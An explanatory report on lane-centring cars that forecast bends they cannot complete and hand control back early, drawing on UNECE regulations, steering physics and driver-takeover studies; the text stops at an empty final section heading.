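# Automated vehicles that decline manoeuvres they cannot complete: forecasting failure, early handover and the safety case

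## Handing control back: the basic ideas

Lane centring steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. Together with cruise control, which manages speed, it takes over most of the physical work of driving on an open road. Most of these systems require the driver to watch the road the whole time, while a smaller number let drivers look away until the car alerts them. Neither kind can follow every bend or complete every lane change.

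Suppose a car with lane centring is following a rural road at 80 km/h, and the road curves left more tightly than the driver expected. Halfway round, the steering motor reaches its maximum force. The car drifts towards the outside of its lane and a chime sounds. The driver has to grip the wheel, judge how much steering is missing and add it while the car is leaving its lane. Now suppose that the same car, 200 metres before the bend, compares the curve ahead with what its steering can supply, finds a shortfall and signals the driver to take over. At 80 km/h that leaves about nine seconds of straight road, so the driver is already steering when the car enters the bend.

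Declining a manoeuvre before it starts is a *refusal*. Returning control before the manoeuvre begins, with time to prepare, is *early handover*.

### How lane centring works

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) describe the parts of a generic system in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A camera finds the lane markings, sometimes with help from radar or other sensors. The control software uses the markings to work out a reference trajectory, the line the car should follow. This is often the middle of the lane, but in a bend it may be nearer the inside marking, because human drivers also tend to cut in a little.

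The software then computes the car's sideways distance from that line and the angle between its heading and the line, and uses these two errors to determine the correction. Some designs add a term for the curvature ahead, so that the wheels start turning before an error has built up. The correction goes to the power steering as a torque (turning force) command, the steering system combines it with the driver's own input, and the front wheels turn. Sensors measure the car's resulting speed, rotation and sideways acceleration, and the cycle repeats. Lane keeping assist, a simpler related system, intervenes only as the car approaches the edge of the lane.

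Designers may cap the steering motor's torque so that a driver can always overpower it, and Becker and colleagues note that the same cap can prevent the system from steering through some bends. The car in the example may therefore have no fault. It may also have much of the information needed for a forecast, since lane sensors can measure the road's curvature and a digital map can show its shape further ahead. It is less certain that software can turn that information into a reliable forecast.

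### What the driver may do in the meantime

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system helps with both at once while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is engaged. A Level 3 system works in some circumstances and needs a driver ready to take over when given notice. A Level 4 system needs no driver but works only under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system works everywhere.

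For handover, the important distinction is between Level 2, or *driver assistance*, and Level 3, or *conditional automation*. Driver assistance falls under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a vehicle regulation of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It keeps the driver responsible throughout, so in law there is nothing to hand back. If a Level 2 system stops steering in a bend, it withdraws help from someone who should already have been driving.

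The same event is far more serious at Level 3 than at Level 2. UN Regulation No 157, which MarkLines reproduces, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. While active, such a system has to manage all situations, including its own failures. The driver may be reading something on the car's display, so if the system reaches its steering limit in mid-bend, nobody is driving for some seconds. The system has then failed at the task the driver relied on it to do when looking away, even though a Level 2 car that reached its limit in the same bend might be working as its manual describes.

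That contrast is clearer in law than on the road. UNECE warns that the better a Level 2 system performs, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it. To address this, Becker and colleagues split Level 2 in two, according to whether the design keeps the driver engaged. They then graded each hazard on the car industry's scale of safety integrity levels, which runs from A to D (the strictest) and reflects how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. They graded unexpected loss of lane centring at Level 2 as B with an engaged driver and D with a disengaged one, the same grade as for Level 3 and above.

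Their study concerned electronic faults, so the letters do not apply directly to a car that has no fault but reaches its torque cap in a tight bend. The reason for the jump still applies, because a person who has stopped watching cannot resume steering at once, whatever the cause of the trouble and whatever level of automation the manufacturer advertises.

### When the system reaches its limits

A Level 3 system is meant to drive without the driver's help only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. Inside that domain, it should handle everything that one could reasonably expect to happen. The Level 2 counterpart in UNECE's rules is the "system boundary", a measurable limit that the manufacturer declares. Either can be defined too coarsely. A domain defined only by road type and top speed, for example,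 will include a road with one bend that is too tight for the system.

When the system approaches the edge of its domain, it issues a *takeover request*, called a transition demand in the Level 3 rules, to tell the driver to resume driving. The request can combine lights, sounds and vibration, since a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a light alone. Regulation No 157 also requires any on-board display that the driver is using for something else to shut off as soon as the request is issued. The *time budget* is the interval between the request and the moment when the system can no longer cope. Experiments with drivers are needed to determine how long it must be.

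When a driver does not respond, the system needs its own fallback, the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which usually means slowing to a stop. According to Becker and colleagues, the car may steer to the side of the road and stop there if lane centring still works. Otherwise, it may have to stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. They concede that stopping in a live lane would ordinarily count as unsafe, and defend it only as better than continuing at full speed after lane centring has failed. Level 2 cars have a similar last resort. Under Regulation No 171, if the driver ignores a series of escalating warnings, a function brings the car to a safe stop.

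### Refusing, slowing, aborting and failing

UNECE uses "manoeuvre" for a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, which includes lane changes and turns but not bends. A wider sense that includes bends is more useful here, because a car can start a bend, like a lane change, without being able to finish it. Five things can then happen, and people readily confuse them.

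A car that declines a bend hands control to the driver while the road is still straight. The rules for Level 2 cars already include a basic form of this. When the system identifies that the car is approaching one of the system's boundaries, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", though the clause doesn't specify a number of seconds. The car also needs a plan in case the driver doesn't respond before it reaches the bend.

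Slowing down looks similar to the driver, because it also happens before the bend and feels cautious, but the system stays in control. A bend that demands too much steering at 80 km/h may be well within the system's limits at 60 km/h, so the car brakes on the straight and then steers round by itself. For this reason, UNECE requires Level 2 systems to be able to adapt their speed to the road's curvature. Slowing down works when the problem is how hard the car has to turn, but it helps much less on a bend where the lane markings have worn away.

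An abort comes later than a refusal. The system has started the manoeuvre, detects that it will not finish, and breaks off while it still has some control. In a lane change, it can sometimes return to the original lane. In a bend it has no such option because the road keeps curving, so the most it can do is brake while steering as hard as it can, or ask the driver to take over partway through. The driver may get the same chime and dashboard message as for a refusal, but in a much worse situation.

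In a failure with a warning, the system has no control left by the time it abandons the manoeuvre, and the alarm comes as it fails. This is what happens to the car in the opening example. Under the Level 2 rules, if the system is at its limits, the driver is not steering and a front tyre begins to cross the lane marking, the system must keep helping as far as it can and must not suddenly let go. It must also warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration. This is a sensible minimum, but the warning comes very late, because a car whose tyre is on the line has used up its room on that side of the lane.

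A *silent failure* is one that triggers no alert. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in this sense and gives a plausible mechanism, in which the software loses one of the lane's boundaries and starts to follow some other marking on the road. The car would then follow a path out of the lane while the dashboard still showed lane centring as active, and the driver would have to notice the failure by watching the road. Silent failures limit what any policy of refusal can achieve, because software that has misread the road will usually repeat the error in its forecast.

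A *missed refusal* is the mistake of starting a manoeuvre that the system then fails to complete. It can lead to an abort, a warned failure or a silent failure. The opposite mistake, a *false refusal*, is declining a manoeuvre that the system would have completed.

### The argument for early handover

The case for building cars that refuse rests on four premises.

1. Some failures can be foreseen before the manoeuvre starts.
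2. A driver who gets a warning early copes better than one whom the failure surprises midway.
3. The cost of needless refusals is bearable.
4. Evidence can show all of this for a particular system on the roads where people will use it.

If all four hold, a system that forecasts it cannot complete a manoeuvre should not start it. It should slow down if that is enough, stay in its lane if the manoeuvre is optional, and otherwise hand over control in good time.

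Premise 1 is a modest claim and probably the safest of the four. A system can foresee a sharp curve on a good map, but not a marking that the camera misreads at the last moment. UNECE already requires manufacturers to sort their system boundaries in a similar way. They must identify the boundaries that the system can detect and justify why any that it cannot detect do not affect safe operation. A vehicle can refuse a manoeuvre only on the basis of boundaries it can detect, so the value of the argument depends on how many real failures involve those boundaries, which the premise does not establish.

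Common sense favours premise 2, but the premise compares drivers who are warned early with drivers who are surprised, so it needs evidence about both. There is some evidence about surprised drivers. Mole and colleagues put drivers in a simulated bend, introduced steering failures without any alert, and built a model of how quickly people respond. The model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failure scenarios. The experiment did not test advance warnings, however, so it cannot show how much better an early request would have done. A warning can also come too early, if the driver takes the wheel, sees nothing wrong and lets go again.

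Premise 3 is the one a cautious engineer is most likely to accept without question, but it needs more scrutiny. For a given quality of forecast, fewer missed refusals mean more false ones. A driver who gets the car back before every second bend may switch the system off or start to ignore the signal. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. The opposite lane was empty, a double yellow line forbade crossing into it, and the passenger had a meeting to reach. The specialists consistently put safety first, but they also weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance, and considered some flexibility about the traffic rule. The study gathered opinions about overtaking and did not measure the drawbacks of waiting, but even people who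 ranked safety highest recognised that waiting had some.

Premise 4 introduces the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker must state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them and expose the reasoning to someone who may disagree, so a list of passed tests is not enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on draft UN rules for automated driving, points out that the draft relies on this approach and sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

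Those rules apply to automated driving systems. Regulation No 171 covers driver assistance, which is most likely what the car in the opening example has. It relies on an audit of the manufacturer's documentation, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a March 2026 draft that would amend the regulation's requirements on system boundaries and on when a system may start a manoeuvre.

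## When a system cannot finish a bend

A lane-centring system cannot finish a bend if, at the car's present speed and without help from the driver, the car would leave its lane before the road straightens. This depends on the car as well as the speed, since another manufacturer's system may finish a bend that this one cannot. So it makes little sense to classify bends as possible or impossible without naming the car and the speed.

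### Lateral acceleration and steering margin

A car in a bend has to accelerate sideways, towards the inside of the curve, or it will carry straight on. The *lateral acceleration* it needs is its speed squared divided by the bend's radius:

a = v² / R

A car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) around a flat bend with a radius of 250 m needs a lateral acceleration of 25² / 250 = 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The acceleration needed is proportional to the square of the speed, so modest braking reduces it considerably. At 80 km/h the car needs 2.0 m/s², and at 66 km/h only 1.3 m/s².

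The *steering margin* is the lateral acceleration the system can supply minus what the bend requires. At 90 km/h in this bend, a system that can supply 3 m/s² has 0.5 m/s² to spare. One that can supply only 1.3 m/s² is 1.2 m/s² short, and the car will run wide unless it slows down or the driver adds the missing steering.

Road builders usually tilt the surface of a bend towards the inside of the curve, so that gravity provides part of the sideways force needed to turn. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, allow for this by subtracting the tilt, multiplied by gravity, from the demand. A 5% tilt reduces the demand in the example bend by about 0.5 m/s², to 2.0 m/s². That reduction is as large as the whole margin of the stronger system above, so a forecast could easily be wrong if its map records a bend's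 radius but not its tilt.

What the system can supply is harder to determine than what the bend demands, because four things can limit it: the grip of the tyres, the lateral acceleration that regulations or comfort allow, the strength and speed of the steering motor, and the camera's view of the lane.

### Grip and regulation

On dry asphalt, ordinary tyres can hold a car against roughly 8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, more than three times what the example bend requires. Rain lowers that limit, and ice can reduce it to around 1 m/s², too little for anyone to keep the car in its lane at 90 km/h. When grip is the limit, the car has to slow down, because a driver would have no more grip than the system. If something other than grip limits the system, the driver can usually use grip that the system could not.

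Regulators limit lateral acceleration to well below what dry grip allows. UNECE Regulation No 171 requires the manufacturer of a Level 2 system to specify the maximum lateral acceleration at which the system will keep the vehicle in its lane. This value may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans, or 2.5 m/s² for heavier vehicles. Regulation No 79, the older rule on steering equipment, sets the same 3 m/s² limit for lane centring in cars. On the 250 m bend, 3 m/s² corresponds to 99 km/h, so the example at 90 km/h is within the limit.

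The ceiling is a poor guide to what any particular car can do, because the fourth revision of Regulation No 79 also let manufacturers specify a limit as low as 0.5 m/s² for speeds between 60 and 100 km/h. At 90 km/h, a compliant system at the ceiling could follow a bend with a radius of about 210 m, while an equally compliant system at the minimum could manage only bends of 1,250 m or more. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* records an amendment, in force since January 2022, that brought the lane-centring clauses closer to the Level 3 regulation.

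The manufacturer's declared figure is a best case. UNECE accepts in Regulation No 171 that a car may fall short of it in bad weather, on different tyres or on a road that slopes sideways, and it forbids the system to switch itself off merely because of these conditions. A forecast that treated the figure as constant would therefore be too optimistic in conditions that call for more caution.

Both regulations also limit lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. Lateral acceleration can therefore rise by at most 2.5 m/s² in that time, which is the amount the example bend requires. At 90 km/h the car covers 12.5 m in half a second. If the road goes from straight to fully curved in less distance than that, the system has to start turning before the curve begins or run slightly wide at the entry, even though the steady part of the bend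 is within its limit.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) tracks a proposal by AVERE, a European association for electric vehicles, to raise the limit on lateral acceleration to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, provided that there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4°C. At 80 km/h, this would have reduced the minimum permitted bend radius from about 165 m to about 125 m. The European Commission, South Korea and the United Kingdom supported the proposal in February 2020. The Dutch expert replied that the manufacturer's difficulties came from its own design choices, not the regulation, and a year later objected that a higher limit could confuse drivers about which mode the car was in and make them rely on it too much. AVERE withdrew the proposal in autumn 2021.

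The Dutch concern about reliance deserves some weight, and UNECE later wrote it into Regulation No 171. But a system that cannot finish ordinary bends is not obviously safer just because it keeps people alert. An acceleration figure alone could not settle the dispute, because it was partly about drivers.

### The steering motor

A car may have more than enough grip for a bend and be well within legal limits, yet still be unable to turn its wheels far enough because its steering motor's torque is capped so that the driver can overpower it. Under Regulation No 79, overriding lane centring may take no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, about the weight of 5 kg. Capping the motor's torque is a simple way to meet that requirement.

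Wang and colleagues derive how the motor's task grows with speed. They assume that the torque needed is proportional to the lateral acceleration, so for a given bend it grows with the square of speed. They then ask how quickly the torque has to rise as the car moves from the straight into the curve. With constant speed and no change in the road's tilt, the answer is

dT/dt ≈ K · v³ · d(1/R)/dx

Here T is the torque, K is a constant for the car, and 1/R is the curvature, which is zero on a straight and grows as the bend tightens. The last term is the increase in curvature per metre of road. The factor of v² comes from the lateral acceleration, and the extra v is there because a faster car also gets through the transition sooner.

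For the 250 m bend, going from 66 to 90 km/h multiplies the torque needed by about 1.9 and the rate at which it must build up by about 2.5. A motor can thus be strong enough for the steady part of a bend but too slow for its entrance. Two bends with the same radius may require torque to build up at different rates, since one may tighten over 80 m and the other over 15 m, and checking the radius against a single limit would not detect this difference.

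The derivation gives a general formula, but Wang and colleagues do not supply K or the maximum torque for any car. Torque is also only approximately proportional to lateral acceleration. To apply the formula to a real vehicle, an engineer would need the manufacturer's data or a long series of test drives.

### What the camera can see

The steering margin applies only if the system knows where the lane is. If the camera loses the markings, the car can drift out of its lane even if the motor has ample torque, because the software has no correct line to follow. This limit cannot naturally be expressed in m/s², so a positive steering margin is necessary but not sufficient for finishing a bend.

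An experiment on straight roads separates the two kinds of limit, because a straight road demands no lateral acceleration. García and Camacho-Torregrosa (2020), in *The Influence of Lane Width on Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, drove a 2017 BMW 520d along 81 lanes of a ring road in Valencia, at least ten times each, by day, in good weather and near the 50 km/h limit. The driver always had to steer in lanes narrower than 2.5 m, while the automatic steering always worked in lanes wider than 2.75 m.

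They could not tell why. The vision software may process narrow lanes inaccurately, or the system may need some free space on either side of the car before it will steer. A wider vehicle would do no worse under the first explanation but considerably worse under the second. Some other feature of the narrow lanes, such as the pattern of their markings, may also have contributed. Still, the result shows that lateral acceleration does not account for every refusal to steer.

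### One BMW on 178 curves

The most direct measurement of a bend limit comes from the same model and year of car. In *Examining the Effect of Road Horizontal Alignment on the Speed of Semi-Automated Vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez (2020) tested it on 178 curves near Valencia between May and July 2017, counting each direction of a curve separately. The roads ranged from motorways to two-lane rural roads, and the tests took 150 hours and covered more than 2,000 km.

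The car had adaptive cruise control and a lane keeping assistant. The assistant's dashboard icon was green while it was working and turned orange when it could no longer track the markings or process the information. The researchers counted the change to orange as the moment of failure. They drove each curve with the cruise control set at speeds 10 km/h apart and watched the icon. They then narrowed the interval until they knew, to within 2 km/h, the highest speed at which the icon stayed green, which they called the *automated speed*. This took more than ten passes per curve on average.

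Some curves failed for reasons unrelated to their radius. The road went over a sharp crest, a slip road interrupted the markings, or the system had already given up before the curve began. After removing these, García and colleagues had 132 usable values, to which they fitted a formula:

automated speed (km/h) = 16.36 + 0.2299 R − 0.0001274 R²

R is the radius in metres. The formula holds up to about 900 m, and above that they set the automated speed at 120 km/h. The radius accounts for 84% of the variation in the measured speeds, a close fit for tests on public roads. For the 250 m bend, the formula gives about 66 km/h, which corresponds to a lateral acceleration of 1.3 m/s², less than half the regulatory ceiling and about a sixth of dry grip.

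| What sets the limit | Lateral acceleration available | Highest speed on a flat 250 m bend |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on a dry road | about 8 m/s² | about 160 km/h |
| UN ceiling for cars | 3 m/s² | 99 km/h |
| The 2017 BMW, by the fitted formula | 1.3 m/s² | 66 km/h |
| Tyres on ice | about 1 m/s² | about 57 km/h |

Converted to lateral acceleration, the formula gives values between about 1.2 and 1.5 m/s² for radii from 170 m to 900 m. This is consistent with a roughly constant cap imposed by the software or the motor. But the researchers could not test speeds far above Spanish speed limits, so on the gentlest curves the formula may reflect those limits more than the BMW's capability.

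The system did not operate on curves with a radius below 170 m, even at speeds under 50 km/h. A constant cap on lateral acceleration does not explain this, because a 170 m curve at 45 km/h requires only 0.9 m/s², which the car managed easily elsewhere. García and colleagues suspected a strong technological limitation but did not identify it. The camera is a plausible cause, as is a software rule that switches off steering above some curvature.

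They also compared the system's maximum speed on curves with how people drive. On curves with a radius below 450 m, it was lower than the speed that 85% of drivers on Spanish two-lane rural roads stay below, which is the usual measure in road engineering. On curves with a radius below 550 m, it was lower than the speed engineers would have designed the curve for. The BMW's system therefore could not handle most rural bends at a normal pace, though it worked well on motorways.

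A 5.5 km stretch of the CV-50, a two-lane road between Cheste and Villamarchante, has 11 curves and a speed limit of 90 km/h. The formula predicted that the car could not take four of the curves at that speed in one direction and five in the other. When the researchers drove the stretch at 90 km/h, the system was disengaged 35% of the time, but it had no trouble on the curves that the formula predicted it could take. Such a road is plainly unsuitable for the system. García and colleagues worried more about roads where only one or two curves exceed the system's limit, because drivers would be content to leave it on until they reached one.

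The figures describe one car from 2017, and the researchers state that nobody should extend them to other systems. They described the BMW's lane keeping assistant as a system that occasionally corrects a driver's steering, so it does less than full lane centring. An orange icon means that the system had stopped helping, not necessarily that the car had left its lane. The method would transfer to a modern car more readily than the 66 km/h figure.

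### Sixty models on ordinary roads

Wang and colleagues studied newer and more varied vehicles. Their dataset, OpenLKA, combines more than 200 hours of driving in Florida, from summer 2024 onward, with more than 80 hours from over 80 drivers in about 30 regions who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. It covers more than 60 car models and records the signals on each car's internal network alongside video of the road.

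The researchers used openpilot's vision software to measure the car's position in its lane. They counted a distance of more than 0.25 m from the lane's centre as an anomaly, and a distance of more than 0.65 m, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. On nearly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the centre. Because the measuring software also relies on a camera, its readings are probably least reliable where markings are poor. Counting every disengagement as a critical failure also makes the results less useful for studying refusal, because a system that handed back control on the straight before a curve would score as badly as one that disengaged in the middle of it.

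The researchers sorted the failures by the part of the system that went wrong. In a perception failure, the camera misreads the lane. One car on pale concrete with white markings strayed 0.4 m to the right, then 0.8 m to the left as a large truck passed on that side. The driver then took over.

A planning failure occurs when the software detects the lane markings but plans a poor path. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 m to the left where another lane merged from the right, and its system then disengaged, although it had detected the markings clearly. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where its road split, in conditions that were, if anything, harder for the camera. Wang and colleagues guess that Ford's software follows whichever lane marking continues unchanged. If so, some failures that seem to result from the camera's limits are caused by how the software uses the image.

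The steering margin describes control failures. In a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5's lateral acceleration kept rising but fell short of what the curvature required, and the car ended up 1.2 m to the right of the lane's centre. A car about 1.9 m wide has about 0.85 m to spare on each side in a 3.6 m lane, so a 1.2 m drift would put its outer wheels over the line. The researchers attribute the drift to a limit on either torque or steering rate, but do not report which. They inferred this from the car's signals, without access to Hyundai's software.

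They also fitted a line to the cars' position near the middle of many curves, and concluded that cars drift further outwards as bends tighten:

deviation (m) = −8.327 κ + 0.214

The symbol κ is the curvature, 1/R. As printed, the formula predicts little extra drift in a bend. For a radius of 200 m, the curvature is 0.005 per metre and the curvature term is about 4 cm. The constant, which also applies on a straight road, is 21 cm. An extra drift of 1.2 m would require a bend with a radius of about 7 m, only slightly wider than an ordinary car's tightest U-turn. Either the paper uses another unit for curvature or the average effect is tiny compared with the dramatic cases. The outward direction agrees with the Ioniq 5 example, but the formula is unsuitable for predicting distances.

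Across all the failures, the most important single factors were faded markings, low contrast between markings and road surface, and sharp curvature. In a statistical model trained on the same data, the risk of deviation rose significantly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius of about 167 m), and reliability typically degraded above 60.7 mph (98 km/h). The example bend, with a radius of 250 m and a speed of 90 km/h, is on the favourable side of both thresholds. Many cars on sale in the 2020s may therefore be able to do what the 2017 BMW could not.

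It is only a hint, because the thresholds treat curvature and speed separately, although the demand on the steering depends on the two together. A car at both thresholds would need 4.4 m/s² of lateral acceleration on a flat road, well above the legal ceiling in UNECE countries. Wang and colleagues also do not give a limit for each model, and they built their comparison from roughly equal amounts of failed and normal driving, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a typical car fails. The newer data do show that control failures still occurred in the mid-2020s.

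### Limits that systems announce

Some developers publish these limits. The *Limitations* page of the openpilot documentation warns of trouble in sharp curves and explains that the developers deliberately restrict the steering torque. It also lists slippery roads, unclear or missing markings, poor visibility, strong crosswinds and steeply banked roads. The list covers tyre grip, the steering motor and the camera, but gives no speed or radius for any of them, so a driver approaching the 250 m bend at 90 km/h could not tell from it whether the car would get round.

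Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, has an alert for requests to turn the steering faster than the car allows, according to Tessie's *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of Tesla alerts. The entry gives high speeds on steep curves as a typical example. The driver sees the messages "Autopilot limited" and "Steering rate saturated", and the system continues with reduced functions.

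A related alert concerns the steering angle, which the car limits according to its speed. According to Tessie's *APP_w040_autopilotAngleSaturated*, when Autopilot's software requests an angle above that limit, Autopilot disengages and sounds a chime, but the screen displays no message. Tessie lists both alerts as extremely rare. Both occur only after a steering request exceeds the limit, so by the time the driver hears the chime, the car needs more steering than Autopilot can provide.

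## What a failure in mid-bend leaves the driver

A driver who takes over halfway round a bend has to stop the car's outward drift as well as follow the curve. The driver must also turn the wheel with a force they have not felt, because the motor was supplying it. They have to add only the shortfall if the motor has reached its limit but is still applying force, and all of the force if the motor has cut out. Both failures begin with a small drift, so the driver cannot easily tell at first how much force to add.

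In ordinary driving, where drivers look guides how they steer. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automated steering breaks this link, because looking into the bend no longer leads the driver to move the wheel. The paper cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked further ahead while the steering was automatic, but strayed further sideways when they took over to avoid an obstacle.

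### Time to lane crossing

*Time to lane crossing* is how long the car will take to leave its lane if nobody corrects the steering. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of room on each side. If the steering falls short by a constant lateral acceleration Δa, the sideways drift d after t seconds is approximately

d = ½ · Δa · t²

and the car reaches the line after

t = √(2d / Δa)

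In the 250 m bend at 90 km/h, a system that can hold only 1.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration falls 1.2 m/s² short of the 2.5 m/s² required, which gives the driver about 1.2 s, or 30 m of road. If the wheels return to straight ahead, the shortfall is the full 2.5 m/s² and the driver has about 0.85 s.

The car drifts only about 0.22 m, a quarter of the available room, in the first half of those 1.2 s, because drift grows with the square of time. Lane-centring systems wander nearly that much on straight roads, so an attentive driver may not see anything unusual yet. The car covers the other 0.68 m in the remaining 0.6 s.

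A driver who starts steering only when the tyre touches the line is too late, because the car is by then moving sideways at about 1.5 m/s. The table shows how soon the driver would have to begin. It assumes that the correction takes effect instantly and supplies 2 m/s² more lateral acceleration than the bend requires, which would use just over half of the grip available on a dry road. The figures are illustrative.

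| Failure in the 250 m bend at 90 km/h | Tyre reaches the line | Latest useful correction |
|---|---|---|
| System still supplies 1.3 m/s² | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Same, but car starts 0.2 m outside the lane's centre | 1.1 s | 0.85 s |
| Wheels return to straight ahead | 0.85 s | 0.57 s |
| Same, but car starts 0.2 m outside the lane's centre | 0.75 s | 0.5 s |

The rows with an offset matter because lane-centring systems tend to run wide in bends, as Wang and colleagues found.

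The table is pessimistic in assuming that the whole shortfall appears at once. If the road tightens steadily over 50 m, the shortfall builds up gradually, and the car in the first row takes about 1.7 s to reach the line after its motor hits the limit. A sudden shortfall better describes a system that switches off mid-bend.

### Two production cars in the same bend

In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers around a bend of this radius on a test track in Chengdu. The lane was 3.6 m wide, and both cars stayed in it at 60 km/h. At 90 km/h, Vehicle A followed the bend for 7 s and then drifted out of the lane, while Vehicle B came within 0.2 m of the line but recovered. At 120 km/h, both left the lane.

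Neither car issued a takeover request. Both gave lane-departure warnings, but at 90 km/h Vehicle A's came only 0.79 s before the car crossed the line, with 0.21 m of room left. At 120 km/h, the warnings came 0.42 s before crossing in Vehicle A and 0.47 s in Vehicle B. Both cars also switched off their lane-keeping functions as soon as they gave the warning.

At 90 km/h, Vehicle A drifted more slowly than the car in the calculation. It averaged about 0.27 m/s over its last 0.21 m of drift, whereas a car 1.2 m/s² short of the lateral acceleration it needed would by then be moving sideways at over 1 m/s. Vehicle A was therefore probably steering only slightly less than it needed to. A driver watching the lane would have had more than 1.2 s to respond, but one who waited for the alarm would have had less.

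Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 s to take over steering. They added the 0.47 s warning time to 1.40 s, the average time before impact at which drivers took over in separate tests with obstacles on a straight road. They did not measure takeover time in the bend, where the test drivers let the cars leave the lane, so the sum is weak evidence about how long a driver needs there.

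A crash they describe from October 2022 is more informative. A car with Level 2 assistance entered a curved motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down, and its automatic steering stopped without warning 2.4 s before impact. The car was leaving its lane 0.65 s after the steering stopped. The driver began braking and steering 1.65 s after it stopped, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. A response time of 1.65 s is unremarkable for a driver who receives no warning, but here it was one second too late to keep the car in its lane.

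### Drivers' responses to silent steering failures

The simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues is the most systematic evidence on silent failures in bends. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) on a 3 m wide road with 80 m radius bends. In each 15-second trial, the automatic steering developed a constant error. The mildest errors were barely noticeable, while the most severe sent the car straight on.

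The researchers used 28 variations, in which an uncorrected car would have left the road after 2.2 s to 19.5 s. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. In half of the 192 trials, they also did a memory task in which they listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button when they heard certain ones and kept count.

The most severe failure is a check on the formula above. This bend requires 0.8 m/s², and the simulation treated the car as a single point with 1.5 m of road on each side, so the formula gives 1.9 s. The simulated time was 2.2 s, longer mostly because the steering error built up over half a second.

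Without the memory task, the average results fit a straight line:

time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available at the failure

In the most severe failure, drivers took over after about 1.1 s, with another 1.1 s remaining before the car would leave the road. When they had 4.7 s available, they took over after about 2.7 s, with 2.0 s remaining. Each additional second available added only about 0.36 s of margin, because drivers responded more slowly to gentler drifts. Response times measured in slow drifts are therefore a poor guide to response times in fast ones, and vice versa.

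Drivers also made larger first corrections when they had less time left, typically turning the wheel about 36 degrees with 1 s left and about 64 degrees with half a second left. The memory task reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 s. It also made the first correction about 12% smaller than it would have been with the same time left but no task.

### Why slow responses matter more than the average

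The drivers always took over before leaving the road, and went off it afterwards in only nine trials. But Mole and colleagues were more interested in how often a driver would respond too late, so they used their results to simulate many drivers, and counted a takeover with less than half a second left as a lane exit.

For a failure that leaves 2 s, the average driver takes over with about 1.05 s left, twice the threshold. The model still predicts that 1.3% of such failures end in a lane exit. With the memory task, the average margin falls by only about a tenth of a second, but the predicted share of exits rises to 4.4%. A small delay hardly affects most responses, which are well inside the deadline, but it pushes many of the slower ones past the deadline. An engineer who looked only at average response times could easily overlook this threefold increase in lane exits.

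Choosing better drivers would only partly solve this. Differences between people accounted for about 35% of the variation in the model's predictions and differences within the same person for about 61%, so someone who responds quickly to one failure may respond slowly to the next.

The predictions are probably optimistic. Every trial contained a failure, so the participants expected one, and they were looking ahead with no traffic to deal with. In research on announced takeovers, drivers who did not expect the request took about 1 s longer to respond than those who had experienced one before. When Mole and colleagues added 1 s to the response times, the predicted share of lane exits rose above 75% on both of their example roads, a rural bend (500 m radius, 60 mph) and a motorway bend (2,000 m radius, 70 mph).

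The rural example also overstates how much time the driver has. The 1.6 s is the time until the centre of the car crosses the line, but if the car has 0.9 m of room on each side, its outer tyre would reach the line after about 1.1 s.

On the other hand, the simulator did not move and made no driving sounds, so participants could not feel or hear the car going wrong. Surprise may also delay real drivers by less than the added second. The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested driver-assistance systems in heavy traffic and recorded inadequate lane centring every 11.3 miles on average, or about once every half hour. Drivers who see their car wander that often have some reason to stay alert, although minor lapses in slow traffic do little to prepare them for a shortfall of 2.5 m/s² in a bend. The 75% figure is best read as showing how sensitive the outcome is to delay, not as a forecast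 for real roads.

### Tests in real traffic and on straight roads

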